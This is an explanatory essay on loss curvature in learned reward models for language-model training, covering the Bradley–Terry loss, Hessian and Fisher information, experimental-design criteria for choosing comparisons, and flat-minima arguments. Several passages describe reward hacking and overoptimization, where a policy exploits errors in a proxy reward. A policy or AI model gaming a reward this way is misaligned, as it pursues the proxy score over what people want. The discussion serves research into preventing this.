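# Is Higher Loss Curvature Good or Bad for Learned Reward Functions?

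## How a reward function is learned and what loss curvature measures

A reward function assigns a number to a piece of behaviour, and reinforcement learning adjusts a system until its behaviour gets high numbers. Nobody has a formula for a helpful or honest response, so language model developers usually learn the reward function from people. They show an annotator two responses to the same prompt, record which one the annotator prefers, and fit a neural network, called the reward model, whose scores predict such choices. Fitting means searching for parameter values that make the training loss as low as possible, where the loss measures how badly the scores predict the recorded choices.

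Loss curvature measures how steeply the loss rises around the minimum that this search finds. Researchers disagree about whether a learned reward function should have more of it. Statisticians who design experiments treat high curvature as information, because if the loss rises fast in every direction, the data rule out all but a small range of parameter values and so determine the reward precisely. Many neural network researchers prefer a flat minimum, which they expect to carry over better to cases outside the training set. They worry that at a sharp minimum, a slight change in the data could greatly increase the model's loss.

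### From comparisons to a policy

Developers collect comparisons because people find it easier to judge two responses than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on several language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The user prefers the longer reply, and that choice is the only feedback the reward model receives from this comparison.

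The standard way to turn such bits into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a hidden score r and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the gap between two scores. For a prompt x and responses a and b,

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

At a score gap of 0, the model predicts that annotators choose each response half the time; they choose the higher-scored response 88% of the time at a gap of 2 and 98% of the time at a gap of 4. The training loss is the average of −log σ(score of the winner − score of the loser) over all recorded comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is ordinary logistic regression on reward differences. The scores therefore have no absolute meaning, and adding the same constant to the score of every response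 to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the loss.

The model also greatly simplifies human preferences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference in rewards matters, and each comparison is independent of the others and of who the annotator was. Real annotators often violate these assumptions, which matters for the distinction between curvature and noise discussed below.

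With a reward model in hand, developers train a policy, the language model that writes the responses. The policy should earn a high reward without drifting too far from a reference policy π₀, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The objective is therefore to choose the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, a)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E averages over prompts and over the policy's own responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and τ sets the price of differing. For each prompt the exact solution is simple to state: π(a | x) is proportional to π₀(a | x) · exp(r(x, a) / τ). The best policy is the old one, reweighted exponentially by reward. In practice developers approach it by gradient methods, of which Proximal Policy Optimization is the best known.

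The penalty exists because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy that strays far from the responses the annotators saw can exploit the reward model's errors. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the penalty also slows training, and that some recent projects have dropped it for tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer.

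### The curvature of a single comparison

Suppose first that the reward is linear, so r(x, a) = θᵀφ(x, a), where φ is a list of numerical features of the prompt x and response a, and θ is a list of weights. The last layer of a typical reward model has this form. The model is a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single score, and that layer is linear in the features that the rest of the network computes. Liu and colleagues report 4,096 features for the LLaMA 7B model.

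Let z = φ(x, a) − φ(x, b) be the feature difference between the two responses, s = σ(θᵀz) the predicted probability that the annotator prefers a, and h the label, 1 if the annotator did prefer a and 0 otherwise. The loss on this comparison is

ℓ(θ) = −h log s − (1 − h) log(1 − s).

The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), so most of the terms cancel when one differentiates, and the gradient is

∇ℓ = (s − h) z.

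It is the prediction error times the feature difference. Differentiating again gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

∇²ℓ = s(1 − s) z zᵀ.

For a linear reward at fixed weights, the curvature depends on which responses the annotator compared and how sure the model is of the outcome, but not on the annotator's verdict h.

The factor s(1 − s) is 0.25 at a reward gap of 0, 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4. A comparison with a gap of 4 thus adds about a fourteenth of the curvature that an evenly matched pair with the same feature difference would add. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) use this formula in *Reviving The Classics* to decide which pairs to send to annotators. They compare a pair with a large reward gap to a chess match between a world champion and a novice, from which we learn little about the strength of either player.

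The other factor, z zᵀ, is large when the two responses have very different features. The two requirements can conflict, because responses with very different features often have very different rewards. The most informative pair has very different features but similar predicted rewards.

Inattentive annotators reduce the curvature further. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models attention as a factor β that multiplies the reward gap before the annotator chooses. Each label then carries information β² q(1 − q) about the gap, where q is the resulting probability of the choice. This is at most β²/4, so the maximum information per label at half attention is a quarter of the maximum at full attention.

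The Hessian of the average loss over n comparisons is the mean of the Hessians for the individual comparisons. Each comparison curves the loss along its own z and leaves it flat in every direction perpendicular to z, so curving the loss in all directions requires comparisons with many different z's.

### What a neural network adds

When developers train every layer of the network, the reward is no longer linear in the parameters. Write f(θ) for the reward gap between the two responses as a function of all the network's parameters. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work out the Hessian for this case. For one comparison it comes to

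s(1 − s) ∇f ∇fᵀ + (s − h) ∇²f.

The part with ∇f ∇fᵀ is the linear formula with the gradient of the reward gap in place of the feature difference. The weight s(1 − s) is the same and has the same effect. For example, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) updates a neural reward model label by label, and a comparison whose outcome the model already predicts with near certainty hardly changes the parameters.

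The remaining part, (s − h) ∇²f, comes from the curvature of the network's output and is proportional to the prediction error. It depends on the labels and can be negative, so the loss may curve downwards in some directions. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimated the loss curvature of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight language model on a standard set of text and found very large negative values. This was a language model's loss on text that may differ from its training data, and the paper calls the result only indicative, but it suggests that a large network may not be at a minimum of its loss.

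Negative curvature is a problem when converting the Hessian into a variance. The common remedy is to drop the error-weighted part of the Hessian and keep the rest, which is called the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) also uses this remedy. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, show that this approximation to the Hessian improves as the prediction errors shrink and becomes exact when the model fits the data perfectly.

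That reassurance is weaker for preference data. Annotators disagree, so a network can make its error small on every label only by memorizing the labels and making the reward gaps very large. But then s(1 − s) also goes to zero, and the loss becomes flat because the model is overconfident. The error-weighted part can also vanish without overconfidence, by cancelling on average, if the predicted probabilities match how often annotators choose each response. Zhu and colleagues could not remove the effect of the network's bending from their error bound even with unlimited data, and they leave the question open.

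### Hessian, Fisher information and gradient covariance

Much confusion in this area comes from three matrices that look alike. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2020), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization*, define them side by side. For a reward model they are:

- The Hessian H is the average of ∇²ℓ over the comparisons, with the labels that people gave.
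- The Fisher information I is the average of ∇²ℓ over the same comparisons, with labels drawn at random from the model's own predicted probabilities. One gets the same matrix by averaging ∇ℓ ∇ℓᵀ over those drawn labels.
- The gradient covariance C is the average of ∇ℓ ∇ℓᵀ with the labels that people gave.

H and I measure curvature, while C measures noise, or how much the gradient varies from one comparison to the next. If the model predicts people's choice probabilities exactly, all three are equal in expectation. If the reward is linear, H equals I even when those predictions are wrong, because the second derivative of the loss doesn't depend on the label. For a neural network with the Bradley–Terry loss, I equals the Gauss–Newton part of H, so H and I differ only by the error-weighted part.

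C can differ from H and I even in the simplest problems. Thomas and colleagues give the example of estimating the mean of a cloud of points by least squares. H and I are the identity matrix however widely the points scatter, while C is the covariance of the points, and more data does not bring it closer to the other two. When a reward model is trained on comparisons, C also differs from H and I if the model is overconfident. For example, if the model assigns a reward difference of 4 between two responses, it predicts a 98% preference for one of them. If annotators split 80 to 20 in favor of that response, the curvature weight is 0.018, while the weight in C, which is the average squared prediction error, is 0.193, about eleven times as much.

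So anyone who uses C as a stand-in for curvature can badly misjudge how well the data determine the reward. The mistake is common, partly because machine-learning papers often call C the "empirical Fisher". Kunstner and colleagues stress that it is not an estimate of the Fisher information, because its labels come from the data rather than the model. A low training loss does not guarantee that the matrices agree, either. Thomas and colleagues bound the distance between them by a divergence that one badly mispredicted example can make very large. In their experiments with deep networks, however, the matrices pointed in much the same directions and differed mainly in scale.

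### High and low eigenvalues

The Hessian of the loss has one eigenvalue per parameter, each associated with a direction in parameter space. If a direction has eigenvalue λ, a step of length t along it away from the minimum raises the loss by about ½λt². If the loss surface is shaped like a long, narrow valley, the eigenvalue is high across the valley, where the walls are steep, and low along the floor, which is almost level. The data determine the position across the valley but barely constrain the position along it.

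Zhu and colleagues give a small example that can be worked by hand. Three features describe four responses: a₁ = (1, 1, 0), a₂ = (1, 0, 0), a₃ = (0, 0, 0) and a₄ = (0, 1, 0). The true weights are −1, 0.1 and 0.9, so their rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1, and a₄ is the best. Suppose annotators make 999 comparisons of a₁ with a₂ and one of a₂ with a₃. Since a₁ and a₂ differ only in feature 2, nearly all the curvature is along that feature. At the true weights, the eigenvalue is 0.249 for feature 2 and about 0.0002 for feature 1.

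The inverse of the Fisher information, divided by the number of comparisons, approximates the variance of the fitted weights. Here it gives a standard error of about 0.06 for the weight on feature 2 and about 2.3 for the weight on feature 1. The approximation is crude when it rests on a single label, but the data do leave even the sign of the weight on feature 1 uncertain, and further comparisons of a₁ with a₂ would not help. The lone annotator has a probability of about 0.27 of preferring a₂ to a₃, against the true ranking. If so, the fitted weight on feature 1 is positive, and a policy that takes the highest-scoring response picks a₁ or a₂, which are at least one point worse than a₄.

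Feature 3 has an eigenvalue of exactly zero, but this does no harm because none of the four responses contains the feature. So a low eigenvalue alone does not show whether there is a problem. In *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, Miani (2026) separates parameter changes that alter a network's outputs on the data from those that do not, and notes that the latter can arise for different reasons. Some, such as swapping two hidden units together with their connections, preserve the output on every possible input, while others preserve it only on the training inputs. Moving along a direction of this second kind, which is weakly determined, barely changes the training loss but can change the reward of responses unlike those the annotators saw.

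*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) describes a recurring pattern in trained models, with a large bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a few isolated outliers. The analysis extends to transformers, the architecture behind most language models, so the loss of a reward model built on a transformer probably also curves sharply in a few directions and is nearly flat in the rest.

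### Three surfaces that share one word

So far "curvature" has meant the curvature of the reward model's loss. Papers on reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in a proxy reward to get more of it, also describe sharp and flat regions, but often of a different surface.

| Surface | What varies | Arguments that concern it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's loss | The reward model's parameters | Experimental design, flat minima, error on shifted data, caution about an uncertain reward |
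| Reward surface | The response, with the reward model fixed | Narrow peaks of high proxy reward that a policy can exploit |
| Policy objective | The policy's parameters, with the reward model fixed | Methods that steer policy training towards flat optima |

A linear reward shows that the curvature of the reward is independent of the curvature of the loss. The reward has no curvature anywhere over the feature space, but the loss over its weights may curve strongly or weakly depending on which comparisons the annotators made. So a finding that sharp peaks in the reward make exploitation more likely is not evidence that the reward model should have had a flatter training loss.

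Measuring the sharpness of the reward surface also requires a definition of distance between responses, because text is discrete and has no obvious small step from one response to the next. Ackermann and colleagues connect the policy objective to the reward surface, and the reward surface to the reward model's accuracy, but to do so they must assume continuous actions, a Gaussian policy and a true reward that changes only gradually between nearby responses.

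In one family of methods, the surfaces partly merge because the reward and the policy have the same parameters. Direct Preference Optimization inverts the exponential formula for the best policy, so that τ log(π/π₀) serves as the reward, and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. The curvature of the preference loss is then taken with respect to the policy's parameters.

### Two tests of robustness

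Whether a minimum is good depends on how the reward model scores responses that nobody compared. Ackermann and colleagues write the Bradley–Terry loss as a function of the reward model's parameters and the policy whose responses people compare. Training minimizes this loss on responses from the initial policy. After training, the loss that matters is the one on the responses the reward model actually has to score, and measuring it directly would require new human comparisons.

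One test of a reward model is distribution shift, a difference between the comparisons developers fitted it on (the training distribution) and the responses it later scores (the deployment distribution). The two may differ because users ask about new subjects, write in another language or use a newer language model. Such a shift can expose a weakly determined direction, as a₄ did in the small example, but it does not particularly tend toward responses that the reward model scores wrongly.

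The other test, optimization pressure, does have that tendency. Training changes the policy to raise the proxy reward, which can rise as much from a response the reward model overrates as from one that is truly better. Researchers often measure the pressure by the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy. If the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls, they call this reward overoptimization. The exponential formula for the best policy shows how quickly the effect of an error grows under pressure. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely at the start, but the reward model overrates one of them by one point. The best policy produces the overrated response 2.7 times as often as the other at τ = 1, and 55 times as often at τ = 0.25.

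## Experimental design: more curvature as more information

Labels cost money, and developers can generate far more pairs of responses than people can compare. Some pairs give a reward model more information than others, so developers have to choose which ones to label. Methods from experimental design, the branch of statistics that deals with such choices, select comparisons that make the loss curve sharply around its minimum.

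### Why a steep loss locates the parameters

Suppose the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right and some true weights θ* generate the annotators' choices. With infinitely many labels, the average loss would have its minimum at θ*. With n labels, luck in the annotators' choices leaves a small slope g at θ*, and the minimum moves to the point where the curvature cancels that slope:

θ̂ − θ* ≈ −H⁻¹g.

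If there is only one weight, the error is the slope divided by the curvature. Similarly, the steeper a bowl's sides are, the less a given tilt moves its lowest point.

Curvature also affects the size of the slope. When the model is right, the variance of the gradient from one comparison equals the Fisher information I, so the slope is typically about √(I/n). Dividing by the curvature I gives an error of about 1/√(nI). Raising the curvature therefore makes the slope noisier but still reduces the error, because the slope grows only with the square root of the curvature. For example, an evenly matched pair whose only feature differs by 1 has Fisher information of 0.25, so reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 such comparisons, and reaching 0.05 takes 1,600.

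The same holds with many weights. As n grows, the distribution of θ̂ approaches a normal distribution centred on θ*, with covariance M⁻¹. Here M = nI is the total information, the summed curvature from all the comparisons. This result, called asymptotic normality, also implies that if the features of two responses differ by v, the estimated reward gap between them has variance vᵀM⁻¹v.

A cleverer fitting method could not do much better with the same labels. By the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimator of that gap (one whose errors average to zero) can have a variance below vᵀM⁻¹v. The curvature therefore limits how precisely anyone can estimate the gap from a set of labels without accepting some bias.

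Developers usually accept some bias because they penalize large weights during training. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2026) proves an upper bound on the error in this case. It adds the penalty's curvature to the information and shows that the mean squared error is at most (1 − r)⁻⁴ times the inverse of the sum. Here r is a number below 1 that is smaller when the analysis can place the estimate closer to the truth. The factor is 1.5 at r = 0.1 but 16 at r = 0.5, so the bound is tight only when the estimate is already good.

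### Four ways to score an information matrix

One set of comparisons may reveal more about how people value accuracy, and another more about how they value tone. To rank the two sets, a designer has to reduce M to a single number. Statisticians name the usual choices by letter:

- **D-optimality** maximizes the determinant of M. This minimizes the volume of the confidence region around the estimated weights, which is proportional to 1/√det M.
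- **A-optimality** minimizes the trace of M⁻¹, which is the sum of the variances of the weights.
- **G-optimality** minimizes the largest variance vᵀM⁻¹v over a list of reward gaps.
- **V-optimality** minimizes the average of vᵀM⁻¹v over the reward gaps that the designer cares about.

These criteria can rank the same data differently. Let M = diag(10, 1), so that the first weight has a variance of 0.1 and the second a variance of 1. Suppose one batch of labels would add 10 units of information about the first weight, and another would add half a unit about the second. The first batch would raise the determinant from 10 to 20 and the second would raise it to 15, so the first is better under D-optimality, even though its weight is already the better known. The first batch would lower the sum of variances from 1.1 to 1.05 and the second would lower it to 0.77, so the second is better under A-optimality.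 The rankings differ because D-optimality depends on proportional changes in variance and A-optimality on absolute ones. For the same reason, changing the units of a feature can change the A-optimal design but never the D-optimal one.

Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that D- and G-optimality lead to the same design when every comparison has the same curvature weight, the gaps on the list are those of the available comparisons, and the designer can split the budget among those comparisons in any proportion.

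### A worked choice between three pairs

Suppose the total information M is again diag(10, 1) and the developer can label only one more pair, chosen from three. Labeling a pair adds its curvature, s(1 − s)zzᵀ, to M.

| Feature difference z | Predicted gap | s(1 − s) | Information added | det M afterwards | Sum of variances afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.105 | 0.105 on feature 1 | 10.105 | 1.0990 |
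| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 on feature 2 | 12.500 | 0.9000 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 0.018 | 0.071 on feature 1 | 10.071 | 1.0993 |

The best choice under both D-optimality and A-optimality is (0, 1), but it might not be under V-optimality. If the reward model will only have to rank responses that differ in feature 1, a label on (0, 1) is useless and (1, 0) is the best choice.

The pair (2, 0) has twice the contrast of (1, 0) but provides a third less information. Doubling z quadruples zzᵀ, but it also doubles the predicted gap, which reduces the weight s(1 − s) almost sixfold. If the gap grows in proportion to the feature difference, as it does here, the information peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where the favourite's predicted chance of being preferred is 92%.

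A short formula gives the D-optimal choice without computing any determinants. Adding one comparison multiplies det M by

1 + s(1 − s) · zᵀM⁻¹z.

The best pair is therefore one whose outcome is hard to predict and whose reward gap is still uncertain given the existing labels. The factor is 1.25 for (0, 1) and about 1.01 for the other two pairs.

### Choosing comparisons for reward models

Shen and colleagues apply D-optimality to the last layer of a reward network, treating the output of the earlier layers as fixed features. In each round they draw 500 prompts, form 20,000 candidate pairs, estimate s for each pair from the current reward model, and send between 125 and 1,000 pairs for labelling. They then retrain the whole network. Finding the batch with the largest determinant is a hard combinatorial problem, so they give every candidate a weight of 1, differentiate the determinant with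 respect to each weight, and take the candidates with the largest derivatives. Each derivative is proportional to s(1 − s) · zᵀM⁻¹z, where M is computed from the whole pool. One version also counts the information from earlier rounds.

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on two datasets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, with responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The alternatives to D-optimal selection included choosing the pairs with the most uncertain outcome or the largest predicted gap, and maximizing the determinant without the factor s(1 − s). Both D-optimal versions ranked 500 test responses per prompt more accurately than the alternatives and varied less between runs. The paper shows this advantage as learning curves and does not state how many labels it saves. A stronger reward model supplied the labels in place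 of people, so every choice was in fact based on a single score per response.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the annotator as well as the pair. They give each annotator a reliability β for each topic, which scales the reward gap as the attention factor above does. At each step they choose the pair and annotator that together raise the determinant most. They prove that the most reliable annotator is not always the most informative. By the same arithmetic as for the pair (2, 0), at a reward gap of 4 an annotator with β = 0.6 provides about 1.6 times as much information as one with β = 1, because the more reliable annotator's answer is almost certain in advance.

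They tested the method in a simulation with five weights and 1,000 labels, and then on PRISM, where they fitted 3,072 weights to 5,000 human labels. For PRISM, each reward model picked one response from two to four candidates, and they measured how highly people had rated it. One baseline, APO, is an earlier method that selects the pair with the most uncertain reward gap for labeling. Another maximizes the determinant without the factor s(1 − s).

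| What the method selects | Estimation error in simulation | Mean human score on PRISM, batches of 50 | Mean human score on PRISM, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs and annotators, D-optimal | 1.25 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Annotators only, D-optimal | 2.16 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Pairs only, D-optimal | 1.48 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Pairs only, without s(1 − s) | 1.84 | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| Pairs only, APO | 1.99 | 66.2 | 66.1 |
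| Nothing (random) | 3.30 | 68.7 | 69.3 |

The joint method did best in every column. In the simulation, the determinant of its estimates' covariance was about 34,000 times smaller than with random selection. Because the determinant multiplies the variances of all five directions together, the typical variance was about eight times smaller.

The row for D-optimal pairs alone is a bigger problem for the theory. This rule cut the error by more than half in the simulation, where the true reward is linear, but on human data it scored below both random selection and the version that leaves out s(1 − s), which discards part of the curvature. Liu and colleagues also tested the reward models on nine parts of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. With batches of 100, models trained on D-optimal pairs with random annotators were less accurate than those trained on random selections on all nine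 parts. The joint method did much better on RewardBench. With batches of 50, it reached 90.6% accuracy on the easy part of AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, against 79.0% for random selection. But it lost to a simpler rule on Java problems at both batch sizes, and to random selection on Go problems with batches of 100 (58.6% to 59.7%).

The experiments do not show why pair selection failed on human data. It may have failed because the theory assumes much larger samples than 5,000 labels for 3,072 weights, or because human preferences are not linear in these features. Redundancy within a batch is a less likely cause, since in the simulation the rule worked about as well with batches of 100 as with single labels.

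### Designing before anyone has answered

The methods above need an estimate of the reward to compute s, so they alternate between labelling and fitting. But developers often have to choose all their pairs before labelling starts. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for this case, called ODPO. It treats s(1 − s) as the same for every pair and uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which improves a design by repeatedly shifting some of the labelling budget to the most useful pair. This produces a list of pairs and the number of times to label each one. People then label the whole list, and the developer fits the reward once.

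Ignoring s(1 − s) is fairly harmless under the paper's assumptions. Features and weights have length at most 1, so no gap exceeds 2 and the factor stays between 0.105 and 0.25. A reward model with gaps of 4 or more violates that condition, and the design would then overrate pairs like (2, 0).

Scheid and colleagues prove that, on its worst prompt, their method selects a response whose reward is at most about d/√T below the best one, for d features and T labels. They also prove that no method can guarantee a better rate. However, their upper bound is about 18,000 times their lower bound, even ignoring the upper bound's logarithmic factor. The bounds also require at least d² labels, which is almost 17 million for a model with 4,096 features. They put the usual size of a preference dataset at 1,000 to 100,000. With 100,000 labels, d/√T would be about 13 for that model, but the largest possible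 loss under their assumptions is 2, so the theorem describes how error scales but gives no useful guarantee for a dataset of ordinary size.

Schacht and colleagues' method, ED-PBRL, designs the responses themselves. It trains several policies to write prompts for an image generator, so that a user's choices among the resulting images will be as informative as possible. Searching over all possible sets of prompts would take too long, so the method searches over how often each policy uses each word. This makes the problem convex, and Frank–Wolfe can then find the global optimum. Like ODPO, ED-PBRL needs no reward estimate, because it treats every image in a comparison as equally likely to be chosen.

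The tests used only simulated users. In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini chose among four images according to a given style, such as "noir" or "watercolor". After 10 to 50 rounds of six choices each, the fitted reward predicted about 60% of held-out choices, where guessing would give 25%. Random exploration did worse as the number of rounds shrank. It was the only baseline in these tests, so it is unclear whether the method would beat a simple rule such as avoiding near-duplicates.

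### When less curvature or no design is enough

Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that D- and G-optimality are the wrong goals for preference data. Suppose the plausible range for one pair's reward gap is 2 to 6, and for another's −0.2 to 0.4. The first pair has the larger variance, and its D-optimal score is about three times the second's even after the variance is multiplied by s(1 − s). But the first pair's winner is already clear. If the aim is to learn which response people prefer, it is better to label the second pair, because its range includes zero.

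Their greedy method therefore scores each pair by the half-width of its range minus the absolute value of its estimated gap. The scores in this example are −2 and 0.2. They also give a case where the greedy method needs far fewer labels than a G-optimal rule, with d independent comparisons that all have a gap of 1 except one, which has a small gap ε. The G-optimal rule spreads its labels almost evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² to find every winner, while the greedy method needs on the order of d + 1/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

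The gains were smaller on human data. Zhao and Jun fitted a linear reward to fixed features from a 2-billion-parameter model and averaged over 50 runs. D-optimal selection did well early and then stalled, while choosing the closest comparisons started slowly and caught up. Their method matched the better of the two at each stage. They then used the reward models to choose the best of eight responses, with two larger reward models as judges. Their method beat all five baselines, but its lead over D-optimal selection was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

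They attribute the stall to D-optimal selection ignoring the labels, but the version they describe does use the labels through s(1 − s). Their own argument gives a simpler explanation. The errors that remain late in training are close calls, and a criterion designed to reduce all uncertainty selects few of those for labeling. Selecting pairs by closeness alone is also unreliable. In a synthetic test where the hard pairs all shared one direction, choosing the closest calls left the other directions almost unmeasured and did much worse than every other method.

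How much this objection matters depends on how the reward is used. Picking the best of several responses requires knowing only their order. Training a policy with a KL penalty also requires knowing how far apart their rewards are, because the best policy reweights responses exponentially by reward. Reducing uncertainty about large reward gaps is therefore less wasteful for policy training than for ranking.

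In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) question whether active selection is worth using. They trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters with Direct Preference Optimization, collecting new comparisons from the current policy during training. One group of runs used random pairs. The other used prompts where the policy's responses varied most and, from those, the pairs with the largest estimated reward gap. Active selection gave little or no gain in how often a judge preferred the trained model, and each cycle took about 20 times as long as with random pairs.

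Active selection did help when training runs were prone to collapse. When they trained Gemma-2B to be harmless with one of the judges, scores on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points on average with random pairs, because some runs collapsed, but stayed level with active selection. Stronger base models rarely collapsed, and the advantage mostly disappeared.

This is weak evidence against D-optimality, because s(1 − s) gives low weight to pairs with large gaps. It is better evidence that random selection is a strong baseline. Oh and colleagues suggest that responses from the current policy are already varied and relevant, which would leave little for any selection rule to add. In Liu and colleagues' PRISM results, random selection also came within about a point of the best method.

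### What this predicts for robustness

If the model is right, high curvature in every direction protects against any change in the data. The variance of a predicted gap is vᵀM⁻¹v, which is at most |v|²/λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of M. This bound holds even if v resembles nothing the annotators saw. It also holds if a policy searches for responses that the reward model overrates, since no direction has a large error.

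The small example with 999 comparisons of a₁ with a₂ and one of a₂ with a₃ shows how much the design can matter. A D-optimal design would split the same thousand labels evenly between the two pairs. The standard error of the weight on feature 1 would fall from 2.3 to 0.10, while that of the weight on feature 2 would rise only from 0.06 to 0.09. Because the true weight on feature 1 is −1, the chance of getting its sign wrong would be negligible, and so would the chance of the policy picking a₁ or a₂.

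The prediction therefore concerns the low eigenvalues. Raising the largest eigenvalue adds precision where the reward was already precise and does not improve the bound. A reward model could have a very sharp minimum, as measured by its largest eigenvalue, and still be fragile. Given equal numbers of equally reliable labels, the reward model whose comparisons leave the fewest weakly determined directions should perform best on new responses.

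### Precise estimates of a wrong model

All of this assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces people's preferences. If none does, the fitted reward has a systematic error that more curvature cannot remove. Worse, the comparisons that look most informative may hide it.

Suppose annotators prefer medium-length responses. Let length x run from 0 to 2 and let the true reward be 2x − x², which is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle. A developer fits the linear reward θx. Comparing the shortest response with the longest gives the largest possible feature difference, and the two have equal true reward, so each label carries the maximum information, which is 1. After 1,000 such labels, the estimate of θ is close to zero with a standard error of 0.03, and the developer confidently but wrongly concludes that length does not matter. Comparing short responses with medium ones would have revealed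 the preference, even though those comparisons carry less information under the linear model.

Biologists met a related problem in what they call sloppy models, where the eigenvalues of the Fisher information spread roughly evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over many orders of magnitude. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* found this pattern in all 17 models it examined. One well-known model, of how cells respond to epidermal growth factor, has 48 unknown parameters, which its creators fitted to 63 data points. The data left individual parameters uncertain by factors of 50 to a million, yet the model correctly predicted the results of new experiments. Other researchers later searched more than 160,000 possible experiments for a set that would raise the smallest eigenvalue as much as possible. They found five that together should determine every parameter to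 within 10%.

In *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* (2016), White, Tolman and colleagues asked how well those five experiments would work if the model were only approximately right. They simulated the experiments using a more detailed version of the model, with 70 parameters, as a stand-in for the real cell. When they fitted the simpler model to the results, the data constrained its parameters tightly, but the model no longer fitted well, and its predictions were worse than when most of its parameters were loosely constrained. They found the same with models of DNA repair.

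Their explanation is that the original data hardly depended on the details that the simpler model leaves out. Experiments that make the weak parameters matter can make the missing details matter too, and fitting the model then distorts the parameters to compensate. *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) shows that well-chosen experiments can make it possible to estimate a sloppy model's parameters. White and colleagues agree, but add that an incomplete model may then predict less well.

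White and colleagues worked with simulated biochemistry, so their result does not automatically carry over to reward models, but the mechanism plausibly does. A D-optimal rule selects pairs that differ in unusual ways and for which the model cannot predict the preferred response. On such pairs, annotators may well be responding to something the features do not capture. This would explain why D-optimal pairs did well in Liu and colleagues' simulation and badly on PRISM, though the shortage of labels would also explain it.

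One reply is to determine only the parameters that affect the predictions the user needs. *An information-matching approach to optimal experimental design and active learning* (2024) selects training data that carry enough information to make those predictions precise, while other parameters can remain uncertain. A relatively small set of data was enough in its applications, which include materials science. V-optimality, which minimizes the average variance of predictions, follows the same idea. Schacht and colleagues use it for their image prompts, averaging over the kinds of prompt they want to personalize.

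This avoids experiments that would only make irrelevant details matter, but it still depends on the model to determine which data are relevant to a prediction. In the length example, a developer who cares only about short and medium responses would still compare the shortest with the longest, because a linear reward implies that this pair is the most informative about every difference in length. It is safer to collect some comparisons of the kind the reward model will be used for, even if their calculated information is lower. If the reward model will be used to train a policy, those comparisons are hard to choose in advance because the policy's responses change as it learns.

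## Flat minima: why sharp solutions might transfer badly

Experimental design compares datasets for one model. The case for flat minima starts instead from a single dataset, which a large neural network can fit about equally well with many different parameter settings. Some of these settings do much better than others on new data, but the developer cannot tell which from the training loss.

*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) drew wide attention to the idea that the curvature at a minimum might indicate how well the solution generalizes. Its measure of sharpness is the largest increase in training loss found within a small box around the minimum, divided by one plus the loss at the minimum. In a small enough box, the result depends mainly on the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. Even at the paper's sharp minima, the loss rose steeply along only a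 small share of directions, such as 5%, and was fairly flat along the rest. So this measure mostly reflects the highest eigenvalues, whereas the argument from experimental design depends on the lowest.

### Fewer bits for a flat minimum

The oldest argument concerns how precisely one has to write the weights down. A small rounding error raises the loss a lot at a sharp minimum, so each weight needs more digits there than at a flat one. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, combine this with the minimum description length principle, which favours the model that takes the fewest bits to describe. By that standard, a network at a flat minimum is simpler, so they expect it to overfit less.

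"Flat Minima" (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) measures flatness with a box in weight space. The box spans how far all the weights can move at once, in either direction, before the training error exceeds a chosen tolerance. The number of bits needed to describe the weights is minus the logarithm of the box's volume, up to a constant. If the loss rises by ½λt² along one direction and the tolerated rise is c, the half-width of the box is √(2c/λ). Quadrupling the curvature λ halves the width and adds one bit.

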